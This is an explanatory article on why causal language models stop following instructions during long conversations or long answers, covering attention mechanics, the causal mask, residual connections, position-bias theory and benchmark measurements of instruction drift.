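# Why causal language models forget instructions during generation, and how far attention explains it

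## How a causal language model reads a prompt and writes an answer

A causal language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from those before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models, and people direct them with instructions such as "translate this article" or "always answer in French." Sometimes a model follows an instruction at first and later stops, or follows it when the input is short but not when it is long, even though the instruction is still in the text the model is processing. Researchers call this *instruction forgetting*. They most often attribute it to attention, the operation that carries information from one part of the text to another, and argue that the instruction receives less attention as the text grows.

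### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens available to the model at a given moment form its *context*. From them the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the product of such predictions is the probability of a whole text. For a text of three tokens, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, that product is

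$$P(w_1)\cdot P(w_2\mid w_1)\cdot P(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)$$

The network is nearly always a transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the dominant architecture behind AI assistants. The original transformer had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Causal language models keep only the decoder, so they are called "decoder-only".

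A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers ($d$ was 512 in the 2017 transformer and runs to many thousands in large models). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*. Each layer contains an attention block and a small feed-forward network, or MLP. Neither part overwrites the vector at a position; each adds its output to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this running sum the name *residual stream*. If $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and we leave out the normalisation steps that keep the numbers in range, then

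$$u_i^{\ell}=h_i^{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_i^{\ell-1}),\qquad h_i^{\ell}=u_i^{\ell}+\mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(u_i^{\ell})$$

Information that a layer adds stays in the residual stream until a later layer removes it. In the equations, the MLP takes a single position as input, while the attention block takes every position up to $i$. Anything the network computes at the instruction's tokens can therefore reach a later position only through attention. This makes attention a plausible cause when an instruction stops working, but it is weak evidence, because everything else in the context also reaches later positions through attention.

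### One attention head, worked by hand

An attention block consists of several *heads* that run in parallel. In each head, three learned matrices turn the residual vector at every position into a shorter *query* vector, *key* vector and *value* vector. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at all permitted positions, and the result determines how much of each value it passes on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, likens this to a memory in which the keys are addresses, the values are the contents, and the query is a request that can match several addresses to different degrees.

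In symbols, the head first computes an *attention logit* for each pair of positions:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M_{ij},\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & j\le i\\ -\infty & j>i\end{cases}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The division by its square root is there for the sake of training. As Vaswani and colleagues explain, if the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and very large logits would leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from. The term $M_{ij}$ is the *causal mask*: a token can attend to itself and to earlier tokens, never to later ones. A *softmax* then turns the logits into weights, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

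$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\exp(s_{il})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

Since $\exp(-\infty)=0$, later tokens get a weight of exactly zero.

Suppose a context contains the tokens "Be", "brief" and "Why", where the first two are an instruction and the third begins a question. One head produces the following invented logits.

| Query at | Logits for Be, brief, Why | Weights for Be, brief, Why |
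|---|---|---|
| Be | 0, −∞, −∞ | 1, 0, 0 |
| brief | 0, 1, −∞ | 0.269, 0.731, 0 |
| Why | 0, 2, 1 | 0.090, 0.665, 0.245 |

For the last row, the exponentials of 0, 2 and 1 are 1, 7.389 and 2.718. They add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. Now let the values be (1, 1) for "Be", (4, 0) for "brief" and (0, 2) for "Why". The head's output at the third position is

$$0.090\,(1,1)+0.665\,(4,0)+0.245\,(0,2)=(2.75,\ 0.58)$$

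Another matrix maps this result back to $d$ numbers. The layer adds them to the residual stream at "Why", so that position now contains some information from the instruction.

A token's *attention share* for the instruction is the sum of the weights it gives to all instruction tokens, here 0.090 + 0.665 = 0.755. The share is relative, because the weights in a row always add up to one. Adding 5 to every logit in the row would change nothing, and a token can lose weight while its own logit stays the same if other logits rise. A token's contribution also depends on the size of its value vector. If the value at "brief" had been (0.04, 0), the same weight of 0.665 would have contributed almost nothing. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that, in general, attention weights alone don't reflect the magnitude of the vectors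 they multiply.

The attention formula has no term for distance. A key 5,000 tokens back is scored the same way as an adjacent one, unless the queries and keys themselves carry information about position. In practice they do; the 2017 design added a pattern of sines and cosines to the token vectors. Direct access at any distance was presented as an advantage of the transformer over earlier recurrent networks, which had to pass information along step by step. Attention connects any two permitted positions in a single operation. Vaswani and colleagues noted that averaging over many positions reduces "effective resolution", and they used multiple heads to counteract this. Their model had eight heads per layer, each with its own matrices and with $d_k=64$.

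Elhage and colleagues show that the heads of a layer are independent and that their outputs add up in the residual stream. A model's "attention to the instruction" is therefore a set of attention shares, one per head. A network with 32 layers of 32 heads yields 1,024 of them for every token. Many current models use variants such as grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, but each head still computes a weighted average.

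Stacking layers also lets an instruction reach later tokens indirectly. In the example, "Why" took in information from "brief" in one layer. In the next layer, a fourth token can pick up that information by attending to "Why", even if it puts no weight on the instruction. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) calls this indirect route *relay* and distinguishes it from the direct path, in which a late token attends to the prompt itself.

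### Writing the answer

After the last layer, the model uses only the residual vector at the final position to predict the next token. Another matrix turns this vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers also call these scores logits, but they are different from the attention logits above. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the network again to get the next one.

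It does not have to start from scratch each time. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), an evaluation of prompt caching, describes two phases. In *prefill*, the network processes the whole prompt and stores the keys and values of every token in every layer. In *decoding*, it computes a query, key and value for the newest token only and takes the rest from the store, the *key-value cache*. *BeaconKV* (2026) gives the calculation for one head at step $t+1$:

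$$o_{t+1}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_{t+1}\,[K\,\|\,k_{t+1}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V\,\|\,v_{t+1}]$$

where $K$ and $V$ are the stored keys and values and the double bar means that the new row goes at the end. If "Because" follows "Why" in the example, its query meets four keys, three of which were already in the cache. Every further token adds a row, so the cache grows in step with the text.

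This shortcut gives the same result as a full recomputation because of the causal mask. As the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) states, the output at position $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. Later tokens therefore can't alter the vectors at the instruction's positions in any layer, and the instruction's keys and values are the same when the model writes its thousandth word as when it wrote its first. This makes "forgetting" a slightly misleading word, at least with an ordinary cache. (Some systems save memory by keeping only selected tokens, and these can lose parts of the stored instruction.) The query does change as the model writes, and so do the number and content of the other tokens that compete with the instruction for attention weight.

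The generated text also becomes part of the context. If an answer begins in French, that text is evidence that the next token should be French too, whatever happens to the system prompt. Xiang distinguishes this "exterior" record, which anyone can find in the text, from an "interior" one in the residual stream. A model may keep following an instruction because of the exterior record alone, but once its own text has departed from the instruction, that record makes further departures more likely.

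### Where the instruction sits

Developers teach a model to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on examples with a fixed layout. *Instruction Position Matters in Sequence Generation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard layout, *instruction-first*, as an instruction, an input and a response joined into a single sequence. A translation example might begin with "Translate the following sentences from English to German", followed by the English text and then the German. The training loss covers only the response. The paper compares this format with an *instruction-last* format, in which the input comes first and the instruction comes directly before the response.

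The news articles that Liu and colleagues used for summarisation average about 665 words, or roughly a thousand tokens, while the instruction is typically one sentence. When the instruction comes first, the whole article separates it from the first word of the summary, and the distance grows with each word the model writes.

A chatbot's context starts with a *system prompt*, a text in which the developer sets out how the chatbot should behave. The turns of the conversation follow. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, write the context before the $i$-th reply as

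$$[\,s,\ a_1,\ b_1,\ \dots,\ a_{i-1},\ b_{i-1},\ a_i\,]$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, the $a$'s are the user's messages and the $b$'s are the chatbot's earlier replies. One of their system prompts consists of the four words "Always reply in French." After several exchanges, those words are a tiny part of the sequence, and most of what follows them comes from someone other than the developer. Special tokens mark where each part begins, but the attention formula treats them like any other token. It has no term for "instruction". If the system prompt gets special treatment, that is something the model has learned in training.

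### The attention explanation in five premises

Liu and colleagues argued that self-attention tends to concentrate on nearby words, so a model risks forgetting an instruction at the front of a long input. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Translation Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Augmenting Instructions*, called this "local focus" the core limitation of causal language models. Li and colleagues applied the idea to conversations. They found that the system prompt's share of attention dropped from turn to turn, and proposed that this drop causes the chatbot to stray from its instructions. The combined argument has five premises.

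1. The architecture lets the instruction's pull weaken. Later tokens can always attend to the instruction, but nothing holds its weight at a fixed level.
2. As text accumulates, attention favours other tokens, because more of them compete in the same softmax (*dilution*) or because nearby ones have an advantage beyond that (*recency bias*).
3. In real models, measured attention to the instruction is low, or falls as the text grows.
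4. Attention weight tracks influence, so that an instruction with less weight has less effect on the answer.
5. This loss of influence is what makes the model fail, and restoring it would restore obedience.

A fall in the share of attention an instruction receives does not show that the instruction has lost influence. Its content may still reach the answer through intermediate tokens, or the remaining weight may fall on value vectors large enough to preserve its effect. Xiang agrees that a growing context dilutes the prompt but calls attention weights alone a misleading proxy. One reason is the *attention sink*, a token, usually the first in the context, that draws a lot of weight but contributes little content. Even a real loss of influence might accompany the failure without causing it, for instance if the model gives in to a later message that conflicts with the instruction. Li and colleagues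 wrote that their measurement showed "merely the co-occurrence" of falling attention and drifting behaviour, and presented the causal link as a hypothesis.

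## What it means for a model to forget an instruction

In the strict sense, a model forgets an instruction when it stops following one that is still in its context, still applies, and that the same model could follow earlier or in a shorter context. *Instruction drift* is forgetting that grows over the turns of a conversation. Attention can explain a failure only if the instruction was still in the context and the model was capable of following it. Many complaints that a chatbot "forgot" its instructions are about failures that don't meet these two conditions.

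A single slip is weak evidence of either, because chatbots usually choose their tokens partly at random. Researchers therefore compare rates. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, use a *verifier* $V$, a check that takes an answer and an instruction $i$ and returns true or false. If $c_n$ is a context of $n$ tokens that includes $i$, $x$ is the latest request and $f$ is the model, the compliance rate is

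$$C(n)=\Pr\big[V(f(c_n,x),\,i)=\text{true}\big]$$

Forgetting is a fall in $C(n)$ as $n$ grows, with the same instruction and the same kind of request. Running the test without the instruction gives a baseline rate, $C_0(n)$, which matters for instructions such as "never use the letter q" that many answers satisfy by accident. The difference $C(n)-C_0(n)$ is the effect of the instruction.

### Failures that look like forgetting

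When a conversation grows longer than the model's context window, chat software often drops the oldest messages, which is called *truncation*. If the instruction was in one of the dropped messages, the model can't attend to it at all. Counting the tokens shows whether this has happened.

*Catastrophic forgetting* happens in training, when learning from new data overwrites an ability stored in the weights. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026), for example, general methods against forgetting fail to preserve a model's ability to follow translation-specific instructions. Instruction forgetting involves no change to the weights, so a model that fails to follow an instruction at the end of a long conversation can follow it again in a new one.

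A model may also fail to follow an instruction because it was never able to. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on general instruction data and had it translate between English and Chinese, it often mixed the two languages or answered in the wrong one. BLOOM, another open model, did better on this pair but worse on English and German. Chen and colleagues attributed these results to the models' basic command of the languages. Too many instructions at once can have a similar effect. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), models had to write a short essay under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules. Adherence declined as the number of rules rose and reached its lowest level by 80 rules. The essay was too short for distance from the instructions to explain much of this decline.

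Forgetting an instruction also differs from failing to find a fact in a long text. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested models on long interactive stories. Only 42% of the runs with the strongest model, GPT-5.2, survived 20 turns, and the most common failure was contradicting an established fact. To avoid this, a model has to find one particular detail when the plot requires it. An instruction such as "Always reply in French" instead applies to every token, and nothing in a question about tourism refers to it.

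Models can retrieve an instruction accurately and still break it. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), seven models revised research proposals under repeated pressure to improve them. When asked, they restated the original constraints almost perfectly, but their proposals stopped satisfying them. The rate of these violations exceeded 50% in four of the seven models under one judge and in six under another.

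Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, measured this gap by copying the conversation at the point of failure and asking the model, in the copy, to state the rule. The model could do so in 70 of 79 failures (88.6%). They reserve "forgetting" for the other nine, whereas the definition above covers all 79. Successful recall doesn't rule out an attention failure, because a question about the rule produces queries that are likely to match the instruction's keys, but the queries produced while the model writes about something else may not match them.

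Finally, a model may stop following an instruction because a later request conflicts with it. Zhu and Yuan treat a standing instruction as binding only until the user updates or revokes it, so a model that obeys such a change has not forgotten the instruction. Less explicit conflicts are harder to classify.

### "Always reply in French"

Suppose the system prompt tells a model to answer in French, and the model switches to English at token 1,500 of a long answer. The French it has already written shows that it could comply, the instruction is still in the context, and nobody has asked for anything else. Unless the English is a quotation or a title, this is the simplest form of instruction forgetting. The switch is a little surprising, given how much French the model has already written.

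If the slip comes at turn 8 of a conversation, truncation may be the cause, since older models had small windows (4,096 tokens for LLaMA2-7B). One can also ask the turn-8 question in a fresh conversation with the same system prompt. If the model answers in English there too, the cause is the question rather than the seven turns before it. If it reliably answers in French there but often fails at turn 8, it has forgotten the instruction, and a failure rate that climbs from turn to turn is called drift.

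In the third case, a user who has been writing in French sends a message in English, and the model replies in English. "Always" covers this situation, so the reply breaks the instruction, but the length of the conversation may not be the cause. A model that also replies in English when the first message is in English never followed the instruction under that condition. The case meets the definition only if the model answers an English message in French at turn 1 but in English at turn 8. If the user writes "please answer in English", the two instructions conflict, and the question is which has priority.

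### Where the term comes from

The term goes back to two papers of August 2023, one by Chen and colleagues and one by Liu and colleagues. Yijin Liu, Fandong Meng and Jie Zhou, all of Tencent's WeChat AI, co-wrote both. Rather than starting from a measured drop in compliance, both groups inferred the risk from the idea that attention supposedly gives more weight to nearby words.

Liu and colleagues, who named this the "instruction forgetting issue", ran a preliminary experiment on length. They grouped translation data by source length, trained BLOOMZ models on different groups and tested them across the groups. The models did best on lengths similar to those they had trained on. A model trained on long texts did badly on short ones and added content that was not in the source.

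Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the instruction-first format has limited ability to make models follow instructions. The experiment is only weak evidence for that, because it measured translation quality and not whether the model had obeyed an instruction. The failure also occurred on short inputs, whereas distance from the instruction would predict failure on long ones. A later human check came closer to measuring compliance. Two linguists judged 1,000 English-to-Chinese translations and found a failure rate of 4.8% for the instruction-first model, but this counted invented content as well as failure to carry out the translation.

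### Two chatbots talking for eight rounds

To measure compliance, Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts in five categories: multiple-choice answers, the chatbot's character, the format of its answers, facts to memorise, and the language to use. Each prompt has its own probe question and a short Python function that scores an answer between 0 and 1. For "Always reply in French", a typical probe is "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and the score is a language detector's probability that the answer is in French.

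Two copies of the same chatbot then talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. At each round up to the eighth, the researchers test one copy by replacing the other's latest message with the probe question and scoring the new answer. Since the probe stays the same, a falling score reflects the preceding conversation. This is very close to the comparison the definition requires.

Across 200 conversations between chatbots with randomly paired system prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B's average score for following its own instruction gradually fell. GPT-3.5 also drifted significantly within eight rounds. Li and colleagues then scored the chatbot on its partner's instruction, which it had never received, and found that it increasingly followed that one. In their example, the partner is told to respond with lots of joy, so a chatbot told to speak only French would begin to sound joyful too. Drift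 also appeared when the partner had no system prompt, so it doesn't require a competing instruction.

The score could fall because the system prompt has lost influence, because the partner's text has gained influence, or both. By round 8 the context is full of text written under the partner's instruction, and a language model tends to continue the patterns in its context. One of the five categories tests memory for facts, which is closer to retrieval than to following instructions.

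### Longer conversations, with the history under control

Robinette and colleagues separated length from content by constructing the conversation history themselves. The first user message contains the instruction. Ready-made exchanges from a collection of trivia questions or everyday dialogues follow, and a final request tests whether the model still follows the instruction. Each of the 28 instructions is tested with 10 final requests, giving 280 answers per conversation length. Half of the requests are designed to provoke a violation. For instance, after a ban on the word "green", the user asks what color grass is on a sunny day.

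With trivia as filler, compliance fell between 10 and 50 turns in all four models: from 70.0% to 56.1% in Gemma2 27B, from 62.5% to 49.3% in Llama3 70B, from 46.8% to 37.9% in Llama3 8B, and from 38.6% to 34.6% in Gemma 7B. Fifty turns came to only about 4,700 tokens. The researchers also edited the chatbot's earlier replies so that all of them followed the instruction, or so that none did. These are the results for Llama3 70B:

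| History, with trivia as filler | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier replies all follow the instruction | 83.2% | 82.1% | 77.5% |
| Earlier replies unedited | 62.5% | 52.9% | 49.3% |
| Earlier replies all violate the instruction | 58.9% | 31.1% | 16.1% |
| Replies unedited, no instruction given | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.4% |

The histories in each column are nearly equal in length, yet the loss from 10 to 50 turns ranges from 6 points to 43. For this model, the content of the intervening text mattered far more than its length. Gemma2 27B, by contrast, lost 12 to 14 points with all three kinds of history, edited or unedited, as one would expect if length itself caused the loss.

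### How large the problem is now

The models in those experiments are old, and most newer models still follow a single standing rule after a dozen turns. Zhu and Yuan tested seven, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in conversations where the user states a rule at the start and then asks related questions without repeating it. An answer counts as a success only if it follows the rule and does what the user has just asked. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Six of the models averaged above 90%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64% to 54%.

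The other six models were tested on numerical, format and logical rules up to turn 50. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. There were 72 answers at each of these turns, so the drop between turns 12 and 50 is a difference of three answers.

*ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark with several constraints per conversation, likewise shows no effect of length between 4 and 10 user turns. Compliance rose by an estimated 0.53 points per turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so a loss of roughly two points over the whole range is still possible. Compliance also did not fall consistently with the number of turns since the user had stated a constraint.

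Losses are larger over 50 turns and in smaller models. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on constraints taken from real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns". With a single constraint given in the first turn, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. Gemini, the best of the eleven, lost up to 12%. The average loss was 38% with three constraints given at once and 63% with three introduced one after another.

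Some of this may be truncation, because the software dropped old messages once a conversation exceeded a model's window. But truncation is unlikely to explain all of it, because accuracy also declined in a test where a new constraint replaced the old one every ten turns, so no constraint in force was more than ten turns old. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level at each replacement and then declined again, often faster than at the start. The recoveries also show that a long conversation doesn't make models generally worse at following instructions, since a new constraint still worked at turn 41. The decline depends on what has happened since the instruction arrived, which fits the attention explanation but would also fit a model that copies its own earlier mistakes.

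Models still struggle severely with very long single answers. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) asked models for texts of up to 500 sections, some of which had to meet special constraints. Most models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, managed this for texts of 5 to 50 sections. At 500 sections, where 100 had to meet a constraint, no model delivered more than 40. Stopping early also lowers the number of correct sections, so forgetting probably accounts for only part of the shortfall.

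### Which instructions fade first

Personas fade quickly, even in recent models. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Four language models rated how strongly the symptoms showed, on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Over 28 turns without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Some of this drop may not be forgetting, since a student who has already described trouble concentrating might naturally move on to other things. But the change of topic can't explain the whole drop, because reminders of the persona slowed it.

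Style rules seem to fade faster than prohibitions, although this is partly an artefact of counting responses as compliant even when the model would have satisfied the rule without being told to. When Robinette and colleagues tested Gemma2 27B with unedited trivia, compliance with style rules such as "respond using bullet points" fell from 67.7% at 10 turns to 41.5% at 50. Compliance with security and alignment rules, most of which forbid a word or a letter, fell only from 72.0% to 68.7%. With no instruction, however, the model already satisfied 63% of the security and alignment rules and 2% of the style rules.

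Subtracting these baselines gives the effect of the instructions. In Gemma2 27B, it fell from 65 to 39 points for style rules and from 9 to 6 for prohibitions. In Llama3 70B, it fell from 38 to 25 points for style rules and from 13 to 5 for prohibitions, so prohibitions lost a larger share of their effect in that model. A prohibition can stop working while the compliance rate stays high, because most answers would have complied without it.

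Zhu and Yuan found that models keep facts best and logical rules worst. The paper's text and tables give different category averages, but facts rank highest and logical rules lowest in both. The gap between recalling a rule and following it was clearest for numerical rules. At turn 50, models could state the rule every time but followed it in only 79.2% of cases. All five failures involved counting something in the answer, such as its words. Zhu and Yuan suspect that the models still had the rule but struggled to carry out or check the count while writing.

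## What the causal mask does to an instruction placed first

Chen and colleagues presented instruction forgetting as a weakness of causal language models in particular, and saw a higher risk for instructions at the start of the text. The causal mask distinguishes these models from other transformers, so it could plausibly explain the weakness. It blocks attention from the instruction to the input that follows, but lets later tokens attend to the instruction at any distance.

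### The instruction comes before its input

Suppose a prompt consists of the instruction "List the banks in this text" followed by an article about a river. The article would clarify which meaning of "banks" is intended, but the model computes the vectors at "banks" without using the article. It has to resolve the ambiguity at later positions, which can attend to both the instruction and the article.

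In exchange, every token of the article can attend to the instruction. When the network processes "the muddy left shore", it can already mark the phrase as an item for the list. If the instruction comes last, the vectors at "banks" can include information from the article, but the network has to process the article without information about the task. It can mark the shore as an item only at the positions of the instruction and the answer.

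| | Instruction-first | Instruction-last |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction's vectors can reflect the input | No | Yes |
| Input's vectors can reflect the instruction | Yes | No |
| Answer can attend to both | Yes | Yes |

Experiments on other kinds of prompts suggest that models can perform worse when early text has no access to later text. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning*, studied prompts with four labelled examples and a new input to classify. The labels were unrelated words, so the model had to learn from the examples what they stood for. Under the causal mask, the fourth example can draw on the other three, but the first can draw on none. The researchers put copies of examples two to four in front of the originals and limited each original's attention window so that it covered every example exactly once.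 Performance improved by an average of 8.4% in LLaMA-30B and 10.5% in LLaMA-65B. Copies without the limited windows helped little, apparently because the model could repeat the label from the first copy.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested Qwen3-Next-80B on multiple-choice logic questions. The model got 66.8% right when the passage came before the question and options, and 46.7% when it came after them, about the same as with no passage (47.0%). Dream, whose tokens can attend in both directions within a block, scored almost the same in both orders. Dream also generates text by a different method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the causal mask.

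Both experiments involve early text that is hard to interpret without what follows, such as an answer option that may mean little without its passage. But "Always reply in French" means the same whatever comes next, so letting the tokens of such an instruction attend to the input would help little.

### Why depth favours the start of the text

An early instruction also benefits from relay, because every input token can absorb some of it and pass it on. The effect shows up with only three tokens. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it may attend to, and leave out the rest of the network, including the residual connections. The attention weights are then

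$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer, the last position holds an equal mixture of the three tokens. In the second layer it again averages over three positions, but their contents have changed. Position 1 still holds only the first token, position 2 holds half of each of the first two, and position 3 holds a third of each. The result is

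$$\tfrac13(1,0,0)+\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0\right)+\tfrac13\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right)=\left(\tfrac{11}{18},\tfrac{5}{18},\tfrac{2}{18}\right)$$

After two layers, the first token accounts for 61% of the last position's content, even though the last position gave every position equal weight in both layers. A third layer raises the first token's share to 79% and lowers the last token's to 4%.

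Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that something similar happens when attention is uneven. They treat the mask as a graph with an arrow from token $j$ to token $i$ if $i$ can attend to $j$. Under a causal mask, the first token is the only one from which arrows lead, directly or through others, to every token in the text. A softmax never gives a permitted token a weight of exactly zero, and if the model's weight matrices are bounded, every arrow keeps at least some minimum weight. Now trace the content of a vector back through the layers. At each layer, part of it comes from earlier positions and none from later ones. The first position can attend only to itself, so anything traced back to it stays there. After $t$ layers, the proportion that stems from token $j>1$ is at most

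$$C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\big)^t$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks with depth, and faster for later tokens. In the limit, everything stems from the first token. A sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of preceding ones, slows this convergence but doesn't prevent it.

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to retrieve the label of one of eight items, with the correct item equally likely to be at any position. Deeper networks favoured early items more strongly, whichever positional encoding they used.

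This gives an instruction only limited protection, because the token that dominates in the limit is often a fixed start marker that precedes the instruction. The instruction's own tokens also fade with depth, although the bound allows them to fade more slowly than the input.

### Depth against length

A model's depth is fixed, while a conversation keeps growing. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the case of uniform attention over a long text. If $x$ is a token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, its influence on the last position after $H$ layers has the density

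$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{(\ln 1/x)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}$$

Integrating this from 0 to $p$ gives the total share of an instruction that fills the first fraction $p$ of the text:

$$S_H(p)=p\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\frac{(\ln 1/p)^k}{k!}$$

| Layers | Instruction is 10% of the text | 1% of the text | 0.1% of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 33% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 32% | 8.7% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 90% | 61% |

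The share approaches 100% as layers are added, in line with Wu and colleagues' theorem. It approaches zero as text is added, which every turn of a conversation does.

Xiang proved a related limit for transformers with residual connections and MLPs, under conditions on the logits and the normalisation. Take two contexts with different prompts of at most $P$ tokens, followed by the same $t$ tokens of text. In a model with $L$ layers, the difference between their final vectors is at most

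$$C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

If the text is long enough, the model must therefore make nearly the same next-token prediction whichever instruction came first. But the constant $C_L$ is so large that the bound is not useful in practice. In a trained model with 160 million parameters, it would become informative only beyond about ten million tokens of text per prompt token.

Under uniform attention, the instruction loses influence because the number of other tokens grows, and the mask slows that loss. Without the mask, every token could attend to every other, and the instruction's share would be exactly $p$ at any depth. All the figures in the table from the second layer on are higher than that.

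### What residual connections change

The same formula gives an instruction in the last 1% of the text less than a billionth of the total after four layers. This can't be right for real models, which answer questions at the end of a prompt all the time. The calculation leaves out the residual stream, which carries each position's own content forward from layer to layer. To include it, replace $M$ with a mixture of $M$ and the identity matrix $I$:

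$$R=(1-\lambda)I+\lambda M$$

Here $\lambda$ is the relative strength of the attention block. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the three tokens in the example have shares of 32%, 24% and 44% after two layers, so the middle token now has the smallest share. Researchers have observed a similar U-shaped pattern in retrieval tests, where models use information better when it is at the start or end of a long context than when it is in the middle.

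Chowdhury measured how strongly each of 2,048 input positions affected the final vector in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights. The U-shape was already there, so it doesn't depend on anything the model has learned. The trained network had the same overall shape, with added spikes, some of which lined up with document boundaries.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested the refinement on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured a separate $\lambda$ for each layer and used these values to predict how much each position influences the next token. They then compared this predicted profile with how sensitive the model's prediction was to small changes in each input token. To make the two profiles match, one profile's weight would have to move an average of 0.62 of the text's length for the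 theory without residual connections, and 0.09 for the theory with measured ones.

Setting $\lambda$ to one half everywhere gave 0.60, almost as bad as leaving out the residual connections. Over 30 layers, that value still amounts to about 15 rounds of averaging, enough to put nearly all the weight on the first few tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues also proved that infinite depth leads to collapse onto the first token only if the $\lambda$ values add up to infinity. If attention's contribution shrinks fast enough with depth that the sum stays finite, later tokens keep some influence.

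These results favor placing an instruction at the start of the text rather than in the middle. They are averages over ordinary web text, though, and the main comparison used passages of only 256 tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open how the influence profile relates to task performance.

### Over-squashing

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) may seem to support the case against the mask. It proves that distinct texts can produce nearly identical vectors at the last position, where the vector's size stays the same however long the text is. For example, if a copy of a text repeats the last token once more, the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the text grows, provided that positional information fades with distance. Computers store these vectors with limited precision, so at some length the model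 has to give both texts the same answer. In Gemma 7B, the difference was close to the limit of precision after about 50 repeated digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

The two texts in this theorem begin identically and differ only at the end, so it doesn't cover contexts that open with different instructions, but Xiang's bound does. Barbero and colleagues describe a more general effect, *over-squashing*, in which the model loses sensitivity to individual tokens as information from the whole text converges on one vector. They bound each input token's influence by a sum over all its routes through the layers, and early tokens have more routes.

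As this would suggest, Gemini 1.5 was better at reporting a 0 at the start of a long string of ones than a 0 at the end, where it began to answer "one" at a length of about 300. The bound is also higher for an instruction at the start of the text, which has more routes, but it is only an upper limit and doesn't guarantee the instruction more influence.

The literature sometimes confuses a model's depth with the length of its context. *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) states that only the first token will affect the output in the limit of a growing context, but the original proposition concerns a growing number of layers. With a fixed number of layers, Xiang's bound implies that the influence of the whole prompt, including the first token, goes to zero as the text grows.

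### Letting prompt tokens attend both ways

A *prefix language model* keeps the causal mask for the answer but drops it within the prompt, so an instruction at the front can attend to the input that follows. Generation doesn't require a mask there, because the whole prompt is available before the model writes anything. Wu and colleagues proved that, with a prefix mask, influence converges on the prefix as a whole and every token in it keeps a share above some positive minimum. The instruction therefore keeps some influence instead of losing it all to the first token. But an instruction placed before the input in the same prefix also loses the advantage that the causal mask gives to early tokens.

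Developers can't switch off the causal mask in a finished model unless they also train the model with the changed mask. When Gong and colleagues switched it off in LLaMA without this training, the model's performance fell to the level of random guessing.

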